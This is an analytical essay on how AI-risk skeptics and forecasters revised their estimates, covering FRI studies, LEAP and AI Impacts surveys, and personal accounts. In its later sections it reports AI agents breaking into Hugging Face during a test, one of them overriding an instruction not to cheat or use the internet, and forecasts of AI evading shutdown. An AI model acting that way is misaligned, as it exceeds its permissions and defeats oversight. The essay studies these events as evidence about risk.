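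The study began just after GPT-4 came out, during an especially exciting period in AI. The skeptics' median hardly moved over the study, which is some evidence that news about capability did not worry them much. But FRI recorded their first estimates after the release, so the study cannot show how much GPT-4 had already changed their views.

Scientists in other fields do not often abandon their positions in such projects either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the answers of 29 scholars from 13 projects in which opponents designed and ran research together. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not moved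 far enough. These are self-reports from people whose projects reached publication or came close, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

FRI's participants look more flexible than the scholars by a simple count, since 15 of the 22 revised their estimates for some reason other than correcting a typing error, but the size of their revisions is less impressive. They also had less evidence, because the scholars could usually look at the results of a new experiment, while the AI forecasters had mainly each other's arguments and the news.

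### Why the arguments did not settle it

In a survey at the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups generally described the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed one exception. The skeptics' account of the concerned position left out that group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

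That omission matters because it concerns each group's starting assumption. Skeptics tended to treat survival as the normal outcome and extinction as the end of a long chain of failures. Many concerned participants did the reverse. Suppose there are four independent steps, each with an 80% chance of going well. The risk of extinction is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, if humanity dies out only when all four go badly, but 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, if it survives only when all four go well. Two people can therefore agree about every step and still reach risk estimates hundreds of times apart. A better AI model might change the 80%, but people could not tell from its test scores which calculation is right.

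The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics preferred to ask how often similar predictions had come true. In the discussion below FRI's summary, one commenter suggested that the concerned group might rely on theory because of what it was predicting, not because it preferred theory, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory of why it will happen. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that if a complicated argument fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. He also thought that people who work on AI safety had more reason to be biased, because if they were right they would be among the most important people in history. Both points are reasonable, but the skeptics' record comes from questions that were open for an average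 of 214 days, not from forecasts about 2100.

The skeptics disagreed with the concerned group mainly about the probability of disaster this century, and much less about whether AI would become powerful or deserved attention. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, compared with a median of 88% in the concerned group. One skeptic said that he and his colleagues regarded even a 1% risk as high. Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

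### Scoring a possible crux

FRI wanted to find cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. An event that would terrify everyone makes a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a measure called value of information, which takes into account both how likely each answer is and how much it would change a person's estimate. If *C* is the possible crux and *U* is the existential catastrophe,

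VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U)).

Here *D* measures the distance between a new probability *p* and an old one *q*:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The logarithms are base 10. If the answer doesn't change the estimate, *p* equals *q* and *D* is zero. The logarithm makes a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than on a plain percentage scale, which helps in comparing people whose estimates are very low.

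The study gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The distances of these two estimates from her current one are 0.00797 and 0.00266, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217. The question's value is about 2.1% of that, which made it a good crux by the study's standards.

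The comparison with the maximum is necessary because skeptics are already so sure of the answer. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth about 0.24 to someone who gives it a 25% chance, but only about 0.0034 to someone who gives it a 0.1% chance. Under Carlsmith's limit, the second person can also expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising her estimate above 1%.

### Weak and strong cruxes

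Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes and four for forecasts of about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened, and the researchers calculated what that risk estimate would be if the event didn't happen. The table shows some of the group medians. The two questions on dangerous capabilities and repeated disasters are from the hour-long forecasts.

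| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / no | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 65% | 25% / 16% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 24% |
| US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 25% |
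| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 5% | 17% / 23% |
| Median superforecaster puts the AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32% |

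Ordinary capability progress would have done little to change the skeptics' views. They thought reliable AI coding was slightly more likely than the concerned group did, but the median skeptic would not have changed their risk estimate whether or not it happened. The skeptics were also twice as optimistic as the concerned group that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem. Faster economic growth would not have changed the median estimate in either group, partly because many participants saw no clear connection between growth and the danger, and partly because 4% growth did not seem very unusual. A skeptic from this group who has seen today's coding agents and not changed their view is therefore responding as most of the group said they would.

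The pace of progress might matter more to skeptics than these answers suggest. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. FRI also asked about a wider set of severe harms, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Skeptics gave a 7.6% chance that one of them would happen before 2100, a 12% chance for the following century and a 20% chance for the rest of the next thousand years. A skeptic who came to expect everything a hundred years sooner could raise her estimate for this century from 7.6% to almost 20%. One skeptic, under the alias James, said that his view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. Several years of faster progress than expected might shift skeptics' timelines, even though a coding milestone does little to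 shift them.

Dangerous behaviour would move the skeptics much more. If evaluators found that AI could replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown, the median skeptic's estimate would be ten times higher. But the question ranked only eighth for skeptics by value of information, because they thought a positive answer so unlikely. When the researchers repeated the calculation using the concerned group's probabilities for that answer, the question rose to second, and its median value to the skeptics became more than a hundred times greater. If the concerned group was right about what AI would soon be able to do, the skeptics would change their minds more than they expected.

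Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between a skeptic and a concerned participant. The dangerous-capabilities question, in its short or long version, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. In a typical pair, Blake, a skeptic, puts the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, puts it at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, Blake moves to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which widens the gap from 22.7 to about 30.3 percentage points. If it is no, Yael falls to 19.4% and the gap narrows to 19.2 points. Given a combined 22% chance of a yes, the expected gap is about one point smaller than the initial one. On the study's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

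The best crux thus closes only about a twentieth of the gap, mainly if the dangerous capabilities fail to appear. If they do appear, both sides would usually become more worried, but the concerned forecaster's estimate could rise by more percentage points. A demonstration of such capabilities may therefore not bring the two camps together, even if it frightens the skeptics.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the AI risk to 1% if the superforecasters' median reached 5%, but would not change it at all if leading AI alignment researchers halved theirs. The researchers think most participants would take a change of view among trusted peers as a sign that important evidence had appeared, and were not simply planning to follow the crowd. Both happened during the study, and one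 skeptic who followed the crowd doubled his forecast, giving no reason except that most people were above him. Relying on peers may make a group slow to react to new evidence if each member waits for the others to move.

These rankings come from small samples. When the researchers redrew the groups of eleven at random many times, the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely noise. The question about other superforecasters had the most reliable ranking, placing above each of the others in about 75% of the redrawn samples.

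The answers also depended on how long people thought about them. For the two escalating disasters, the median skeptic's risk estimate rose from 0.32% after ten minutes of thought to 1.3% after an hour, while the concerned median fell from 37% to 17%. People did not predict their own reactions especially well. Concerned participants often said that specific new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet a few lowered their estimates substantially that spring because policymakers were paying attention. Skeptics' predictions about what would move them are useful evidence, but they cannot replace asking the skeptics again after the event.

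### The dangerous-capabilities question in 2026

The question asked whether, by 31 December 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) "or a project with similar objectives" would conclude that state-of-the-art models could do three things:

1. "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication";
2. "effectively acquire resources";
3. "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'".

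Under the detailed rules, a model only has to produce an executable plan for copying itself without direct human help, not carry it out. The resources can be physical or digital. The third ability is resisting attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment. The evaluators have to demonstrate all this in real conditions or in tests that closely resemble them, and they decide what counts as effective.

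On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked how hard the shutdown test was meant to be. It might be enough that when one copy of a system stops, the others start a replacement. Or the system might have to break into secured computing clusters and run itself across them, which would be much more difficult. A skeptic who has the easier test in mind has less reason to be alarmed by a yes. James objected that a model might barely have all three abilities and never harm anyone, and that people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards.

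In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was close to what the skeptics had asked for, because it was a real event rather than a theoretical argument. Gaining access to another company's computers is some evidence that a system can acquire digital resources, but it does not by itself show that the system can plan its own replication or survive a determined attempt to shut it down. The question also requires evaluators to reach a conclusion about all three abilities, so no incident can settle it alone.

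Another question on FRI's list fits the break-in better. It was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour, such as autonomous hacking. Skeptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. The events of July count only if the agents were acting autonomously in the intended sense and if stopping a group of agents amounts to disabling the system behind them. Even a clear yes would have left the median skeptic at 0.20%, compared with 0.12% for a no.

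A skeptic from the 2023 study who became only slightly more worried after the break-in would therefore be keeping to what the group had said in advance. An estimate of 0.1% would be harder to defend after evaluators had found all three dangerous abilities, unless the skeptic had explained beforehand, as James did, why those abilities would not be enough.

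## What repeated surveys show as AI improved

In summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its LEAP panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, and it repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Because this matched panel compares the same people's answers, a change in the average cannot come from a change in who took part. It is the strongest survey evidence on how people responded to recent progress, but the question was about the size of AI's impact, not its danger.

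### The same people, nine months apart

FRI used the Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at 8. Each panellist divided 100% among the levels that AI might reach. Her expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by her probabilities:

expected level = sum of (level × probability of that level).

The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

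| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters began well below the experts and closed more than half of the gap. In 2025 they most often rated level 7, a "technology of the decade", as most likely. By 2026 they most often chose level 8, a "technology of the century". The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The public's views hardly changed and ended up further from the experts' views.

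Most people changed their answers only modestly. FRI found that 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. A level is a big step, such as the one from credit cards to electricity, so someone could stay within one level and still have changed their mind. The 11% who went down are more surprising, because AI progressed rapidly during those nine months.

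A rough calculation suggests that the average rise wasn't due to chance, even with so much movement in both directions. If the individual changes follow a bell curve, the 74% figure implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. LEAP began with 60 superforecasters, so about 200 or more of the 264 people were experts. Chance would typically shift the average of 200 such changes by about 0.06, and the average of 60 by about 0.12. The experts' and superforecasters' averages each rose by roughly three times the shift expected from chance.

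The panel also had reason to be surprised by AI's progress between the two surveys. In November and December 2025, FRI asked how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time FRI published the forecasts. The jump was smaller than it sounds, since GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 problems and four earlier models had already solved 3 between them. Still, the score reached the level that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030, and a few months later the experts' average on the Richter scale was only 0.20 higher. That small response may have been reasonable, because a programming score is weak evidence of how much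 a technology will change society.

The superforecasters' expectations about pace seem to have shifted too. In the December survey, when experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress. By the following spring, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047, three years before the median expert. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037. The December questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the larger rise on the Richter scale. In FRI's earlier studies, superforecasters gave much lower estimates of AI risk than the specialists did, so if any group in LEAP resembles the skeptics, it is the superforecasters, whose views moved most.

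### A larger impact may be good or bad

The same rise in a panellist's expected level on the Richter scale can reflect different changes of view. Suppose she gives 40% to level 7, 40% to level 8 and 20% to level 9, for an expected level of 7.8. Her expected level rises to 8.0 if she moves 20 percentage points from level 7 to level 8, or if she moves 10 points from level 8 to level 10. The first change means she is more confident that AI will matter more than credit cards did, while the second means she now sees a 10% chance that it will matter as much as the rise of humans, which is more closely connected to catastrophe.

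The panel's answers look more like the first case. The average expert gave a 63% chance in 2025 and a 70% chance in 2026 that AI would reach at least level 8. For at least level 9, the chance rose from 32% to 35%. These figures include everyone who answered either survey, not only those who answered both, but they suggest that much of the shift came from people who stopped expecting AI to have a smaller effect than electricity.

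Superforecasters, the group that raised its estimate of AI's impact most, are also the most optimistic about it. In spring 2026, 69.8% of them predicted that AI would have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, a higher share than among the experts or the public.

Experts can hold this kind of optimism and still be concerned about disaster. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about AI's benefits. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. The panel also thinks rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely, so an expert who comes to expect rapid progress may forecast both longer lives and a greater chance of mass death. Her answer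 on the Richter scale would combine the two.

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) account gives no earlier LEAP forecasts of catastrophe for comparison, so the current ones cannot show whether anyone became more worried. FRI's 2022 tournament is a poor substitute for an earlier LEAP survey. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a higher chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 than the median LEAP expert gave even assuming rapid progress. Experts could have become less worried over those four years, but LEAP also includes many economists and policy specialists, and the different mix of people would explain the gap just as well.

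### Why low answers tend to rise

If skeptics in LEAP are defined as the people who gave low answers in 2025, their answers probably rose on average in 2026, but the rise might have happened even if AI had not improved. People chosen for an extreme measurement tend to be less extreme the next time, an effect called regression to the mean.

It happens because a survey answer depends partly on settled opinion and partly on chance. A panellist may misread a question, or have just read an article about an AI company in trouble. Chance will have lowered an unusually large share of the lowest answers. In the next survey, it is as likely to raise those panellists' answers as to lower them, so their average rises.

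If the panel's overall average and spread stay the same, the expected second answer is

second answer = average + *r* × (first answer − average),

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of answers, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if everyone keeps the same place in the group. Take an average level of 7.5 and a correlation of 0.7. People who first answered 6.5 will average 6.8 the second time, a rise of 0.3, although nobody's opinion has changed. People who first answered 8.5 will average 8.2. The false rise among the low group is larger than the real rise that FRI found among its experts.

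The problem can be worse for small probabilities. A skeptic might answer 0.1% half the time and 1% the other half, depending on how he thinks about the question that day. If a researcher selects people like him on a day when they say 0.1%, their next answers will average 0.55%, more than five times as high, even though none of them has learned anything. Real answers can be unstable too. In FRI's 2023 study, one of the median estimates from skeptics roughly quadrupled when they thought for an hour instead of ten minutes.

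LEAP's published averages mostly escape this problem. FRI chose the superforecasters for their past accuracy, not for giving a low answer about AI in 2025, so there is no reason to expect their average to rise by itself. Random errors in individual answers also tend to cancel out across a group. But the averages do not separate people who started low from the rest, and a researcher who made that comparison would have to allow for the rise that random error alone produces.

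### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first survey also included the question about how many panellists would choose, in 2030, the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as "best matching" reality. In November 2025, critics objected to the question on two grounds.

They thought that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. In it, AI writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. A panellist who expected less progress had no scenario to choose. One of FRI's researchers replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

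The second objection, which led FRI to reword its report, was that an expected share of votes is not a probability. A panellist might give a 51% chance to a complete transformation of the world by 2030 and a 49% chance to almost no progress. If the transformation comes, nearly everyone will vote for the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, almost nobody will. He could answer with the share he thinks most likely, which is close to 100%, but that would leave out his doubt. He could instead answer with the average of the two possibilities, which is about 51%, but he doesn't expect to see that vote share.

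Both problems matter more when researchers repeat the question. If a panellist's expected vote for the rapid scenario goes up, she may think rapid progress is more likely, or only that her colleagues now need less progress to call it rapid. If people cannot agree whether the slow scenario has already happened, their answers partly reflect what they think of today's AI. The Richter question avoids the confusion about votes because it asks for the probability of each level, though people may still disagree about what it means for AI to matter as much as electricity.

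### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series, surveying AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time it asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The fullest press account is a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

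| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2059 | at least 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% (10% in one version of the question) |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, the date came forward by twelve years, but the median risk estimate in 2023 was the same as in 2016. The risk estimate rose only in the next survey, when the date moved by another five years.

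These answers can be consistent because the general version of the risk question sets no time limit. A researcher who believes that AI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster can start to expect advanced AI decades sooner and still answer 5%. She should change her answer only if she thinks earlier arrival is more dangerous, or if she learns something about how these systems will behave. The earlier date would matter more to someone estimating the risk before 2100.

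The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% may also exaggerate the change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The published version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024, with the answers to three wordings combined, 51% did so. The true increase in this share might be more than ten percentage points or close to nothing. Still, some researchers are very worried. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave a chance of at least 25%, and the average answer was about 18%.

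AI Impacts invites researchers afresh for each survey, so the results describe the field at different dates and cannot show whether any individual changed their mind. In *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, says that the questions have stayed almost identical but the group she invites has changed. In 2022 she invited people who had published at two leading conferences. In 2023 she expanded this to six venues, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. The largest change in the predicted date thus coincided with a large change in the sample. Grace says the wider group's answers on extinction were similar to earlier ones, so the change in sample is less likely to explain why the risk estimate stayed steady.

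The 2024 survey recruited from the same six venues as the 2023 survey, so a change of venues cannot explain the rise in the median risk, though the share of invited researchers who replied fell from 15% to 10%. The respondents were still mostly new people, drawn from a growing field. Portfolio adds that they probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people optimistic about AI's potential. This could make the predicted dates too early in every survey, but it would explain a change between surveys only if the bias had grown.

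The wording of a question affects the dates at least as much as the passing of a year. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, people asked to name a year expected high-level machine intelligence in 29 years, while people asked for the probability by a given year expected it in 46. Respondents also gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task. The date for occupations was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so dates more than fifty years apart are hard to defend, and neither deserves much trust as a forecast. But AI Impacts kept the wordings the same, and both dates moved earlier in the 2023 survey and again in 2024, which is good evidence that the field now expects faster progress.

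Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes AI Impacts for framing its risk questions around extinction. The framing may well push answers up, but it was there in both 2023 and 2024, so it cannot easily explain why the median rose between those years.

The series is harder to interpret as evidence about skeptics, because many respondents have never closely considered the case for danger. In 2023 only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about it a little or very little gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else. When such people give higher answers, they may be forming a first opinion influenced by the news rather than abandoning a long-held skeptical position.

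The researchers' priorities changed a little. The share who would feel most optimistic if AI developed much more slowly rose from 5% to 9%, but in 2024, 34% preferred faster development and 34% preferred slower. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Researchers can think disaster fairly likely by the standards of other technologies and still worry more about other problems, such as deepfakes.

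All these answers are also old. The last respondents replied in December 2024, eight months before GPT-5 was released and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The series shows how researchers reacted to the first two years after ChatGPT, but not to the two years since.

### Crowds and polls

The median date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while LEAP's panel was raising its estimate of AI's impact. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that Metaculus forecasters keep adjusting their estimates, and anyone can join a question. A new median may therefore mean that people changed their minds, or that newcomers with other views joined and older forecasts lost influence.

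A forecast date can also move later simply because time passes. Suppose the crowd believes that a certain system will arrive between the start of 2026 and the end of 2030, with every moment equally likely. The median date is the middle of 2028. If 2026 ends without the system and nobody has learned anything else, the range becomes the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, and the median moves to the end of 2028. The forecast is now six months later, even though AI has not progressed more slowly than expected. This effect would also have pushed the AI Impacts dates later, which makes their move to earlier dates more telling.

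The later Metaculus date is therefore weak evidence that forecasters became more skeptical about AI, though it counts against the idea that impressive new models automatically make every estimate earlier. The date also concerns only timelines, and forecasters could become more worried about AI even while expecting it later.

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News on how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53% called this somewhat or very likely, and that 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for people to control. One poll cannot show whether exposure to better AI raised these numbers. That would require asking comparable samples the same question before and after the progress.

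Comparing different polls can suggest a trend that never happened. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years. In LEAP's public group, the figure was 42.0% in spring 2026. This difference may not mean that Americans became more positive about AI, because FRI recruits much of its public group from especially engaged participants in earlier studies. Although FRI weights their answers to match the population, they may still think differently from Pew's respondents. Among experts, the two surveys gave almost the same result, 56% and 57.5%.

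Verbal answers are also hard to turn into probabilities. LEAP's public group gave only a 35% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The destruction of humanity would be far worse and should be less likely, yet a majority of YouGov's respondents called it at least somewhat likely. In another study from 2023, FRI found that people gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. A change of a few points between two polls means very little unless both used the same question, answer choices and examples.

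### Which beliefs moved

Expectations of AI's speed and impact have mostly risen. There is less evidence on whether views of AI's dangers have shifted, and it comes largely from one change in a median.

| Belief | Whose answers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of AI by 2040, on the Richter scale | Same people, 2025 to 2026 | Experts +0.20, superforecasters +0.39, public +0.07 |
| Date of high-level machine intelligence | New samples of AI researchers | 2 years earlier from 2016 to 2022, then 17 years earlier by 2024 |
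| Date when AI can do every occupation | New samples of AI researchers | 66 years earlier from 2022 to 2024 |
| Date of "weakly general AI" | Changing crowd on Metaculus | Later from August 2025 to July 2026 |
| Chance of extinction or a similar outcome | New samples of AI researchers | Median 5% in both 2016 and 2023, then 10% in 2024 |
| Preference for much slower development | New samples of AI researchers | From 5% to 9% |
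| Chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe | LEAP panel, spring 2026 | One reading, so no measure of change |
| Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | American adults, October 2025 | One reading, so no measure of change |

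## Prominent skeptics who changed their views and those who did not

Surveys can show that people's answers changed, but they rarely record why. Some skeptics have published their reasons, and several also left a record of their earlier beliefs, so readers can see what changed and why. These accounts cannot show how common such changes are, because people who announce a change of mind are a biased sample.

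Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, are probably the best-known examples, but their cases are hard to use as evidence. Both began to warn about AI in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, according to an encyclopedia article copied by PrivacyTools, but either man may have been worried for years before he spoke publicly. Hinton also did not doubt the pace of progress in general. In 2016, according to Prospect, he told people to stop training radiologists because AI would obviously overtake them.

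### Skeptics who became more worried

Soon after ChatGPT came out, the economics blogger Noah Smith argued that large language models would not destroy the human race. He reasoned that all they could do was talk, so they could kill everyone only by persuading people to destroy themselves or by teaching them how. Before he changed his mind, Smith also wrote a post, *My thoughts on AI safety*, explaining why superintelligent AI did not frighten him much.

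Early in 2026, Smith admitted in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had failed to foresee "vibe-coding", in which people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. Code is a language too, and an easier one for a model to learn because anyone can check whether a program works. A model that writes and runs programs can take actions as well as produce text. Smith now worries that AI could disable the software that runs farm machinery and cause mass starvation, although he expects that people could use a rival company's AI to repair it. He is more afraid that a terrorist will use AI to design a hundred deadly viruses and hack into automated laboratories to produce them.

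Smith's doubt about the danger had rested on a claim about what AI could do, so seeing new capabilities changed his mind. The median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study would have given the same risk estimate whether or not AI learned to write reliable code, so Smith's reaction was not typical. His new argument depends on coding agents, fully automated laboratories, and competition that pushes people out of the process. Smith says he is not an expert in biology, and he quotes an answer from GPT-5.2 that describes extinction by this route as a very remote possibility. His own estimate clearly rose, but he gives no probability, so the size of the increase is unclear.

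Some people mainly changed their minds about when the danger will come. In March 2026, Kirgis wrote in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that it had been reasonable the previous summer to think progress had stalled, but that AI's real-world influence had since accelerated dramatically. He revised his view of how imminent cyberattacks, biological attacks and similar dangers are.

The programmer Fernando Borretti went from optimism to extreme concern. In *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026), he explains that he used to hope alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem, because early language models seemed to understand human morality and their failures did little harm. Since about 2024, he writes, developers have relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. He thinks this has made models more capable but harder to understand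 and more likely to misbehave.

Borretti had also assumed that people would want to stay in control of AI, but he changed his mind mostly because of how other people behaved. He saw a professor defend using AI to write papers, programmers stop learning to program, and acquaintances treat ChatGPT as an oracle. He concluded that people may hand over control voluntarily. A skeptic who follows only benchmark scores would miss this. But much of what Borretti fears is a loss of work, skill and political power, which may never kill a tenth of the population. He also describes his old beliefs from memory and calls one of them a vague idea, so he may be another example of what Carlsmith described, someone who had never properly worked out a view.

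### A rise that came mostly from a new method

In mid-2025, Liam Robins published his P(doom), a common shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad, as 3.38%. By August 2026 it had risen to 17.42%, as he reports in *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (Robins, 2026). His working shows that this fivefold rise is not strong evidence that progress changes minds, even though it happened during a year of rapid progress.

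Robins starts from eleven claims that would each block the path to disaster, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that humans could stop a misaligned system. He gives each a probability and combines them into an estimate he calls his inside view, which rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%. He had long expected fast progress, so another year of it confirmed his belief without changing it much. Incidents in which AI systems did things they admitted were wrong made him doubt that intelligence brings moral goodness. He became more optimistic about one claim. People in AI safety had feared that AI would jump from harmless to deadly without warning, but the incidents of 2026 did limited damage and made companies and officials pay attention.

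The rest of the increase came from how he treats other people's opinions. In 2025 he applied several correction factors that cut his inside view by more than ten times. He now considers most of them mistaken and takes a weighted average with the median superforecaster's 0.88% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

If he had kept the old factors, his new inside view would have given about 4%. A year of progress and incidents would then have raised his estimate by less than one percentage point.

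In the new method, Robins cut the superforecasters' weight from 80% to 60%, partly because they had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. With the old weight, the formula would give only 9.1%. The change follows the same reasoning as Matthews's argument about trust, but the result depends heavily on a weight that Robins himself calls largely arbitrary. Robins also says the superforecasters' estimates had risen since earlier waves of the LEAP survey, but he does not give the earlier figures. Their new median for 2100 was 2.4%, close to the 2.13% that a different group of superforecasters gave in 2022.

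### A changed probability or a stronger feeling

In September 2026 a member of an AI safety organisation posted *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer had read the arguments for years and put P(doom) at between 5% and 15%, based purely on "vibes", but privately doubted that anything so strange would happen. It had seemed ridiculous that an AI system might break out during a test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the writer became vividly aware of the danger for the first time and lost an old sense of safety.

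The post gives no new probability. The writer says that today's world will probably still exist in fifty years, which someone could believe whether they put the risk at 10% or 40%. The writer may therefore be far more afraid without thinking the risk is higher. But some of the writer's other beliefs did change. The writer now takes seriously the possibility of very powerful AI within six months to two years, which leaves less time for society to react, and thinks serious loss of control is the likely outcome if society does little. The writer also learned something new from the incident, and was struck that one agent had argued itself out of an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet.

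Feelings about a risk can change a person's priorities even when their estimate of its probability stays the same. In 2022 the writer found a list of reasons to expect disaster intellectually convincing but did little about it. The break-in later made the work feel more worthwhile.

After Noah Smith published a gloomy post about humanity losing its place to AI, readers asked what had changed his mind. He replied that he had always expected something to replace humanity eventually, and that he had written the post in a bad mood because his pet rabbit was ill. Only his fear of a catastrophe that kills people had grown. A researcher who judged Smith by the tone of that post would have correctly concluded that he was more worried but misidentified which belief had changed.

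People can also become more hopeful. Richard Smith, who is writing a book on AI and human extinction, recalls in *(Somewhat) More Optimistic* (2026) that he was deeply depressed in December 2025 and resolved at Christmas to cheer up and be better company for his family. He was somewhat more optimistic by March, but his resolution is not evidence about AI.

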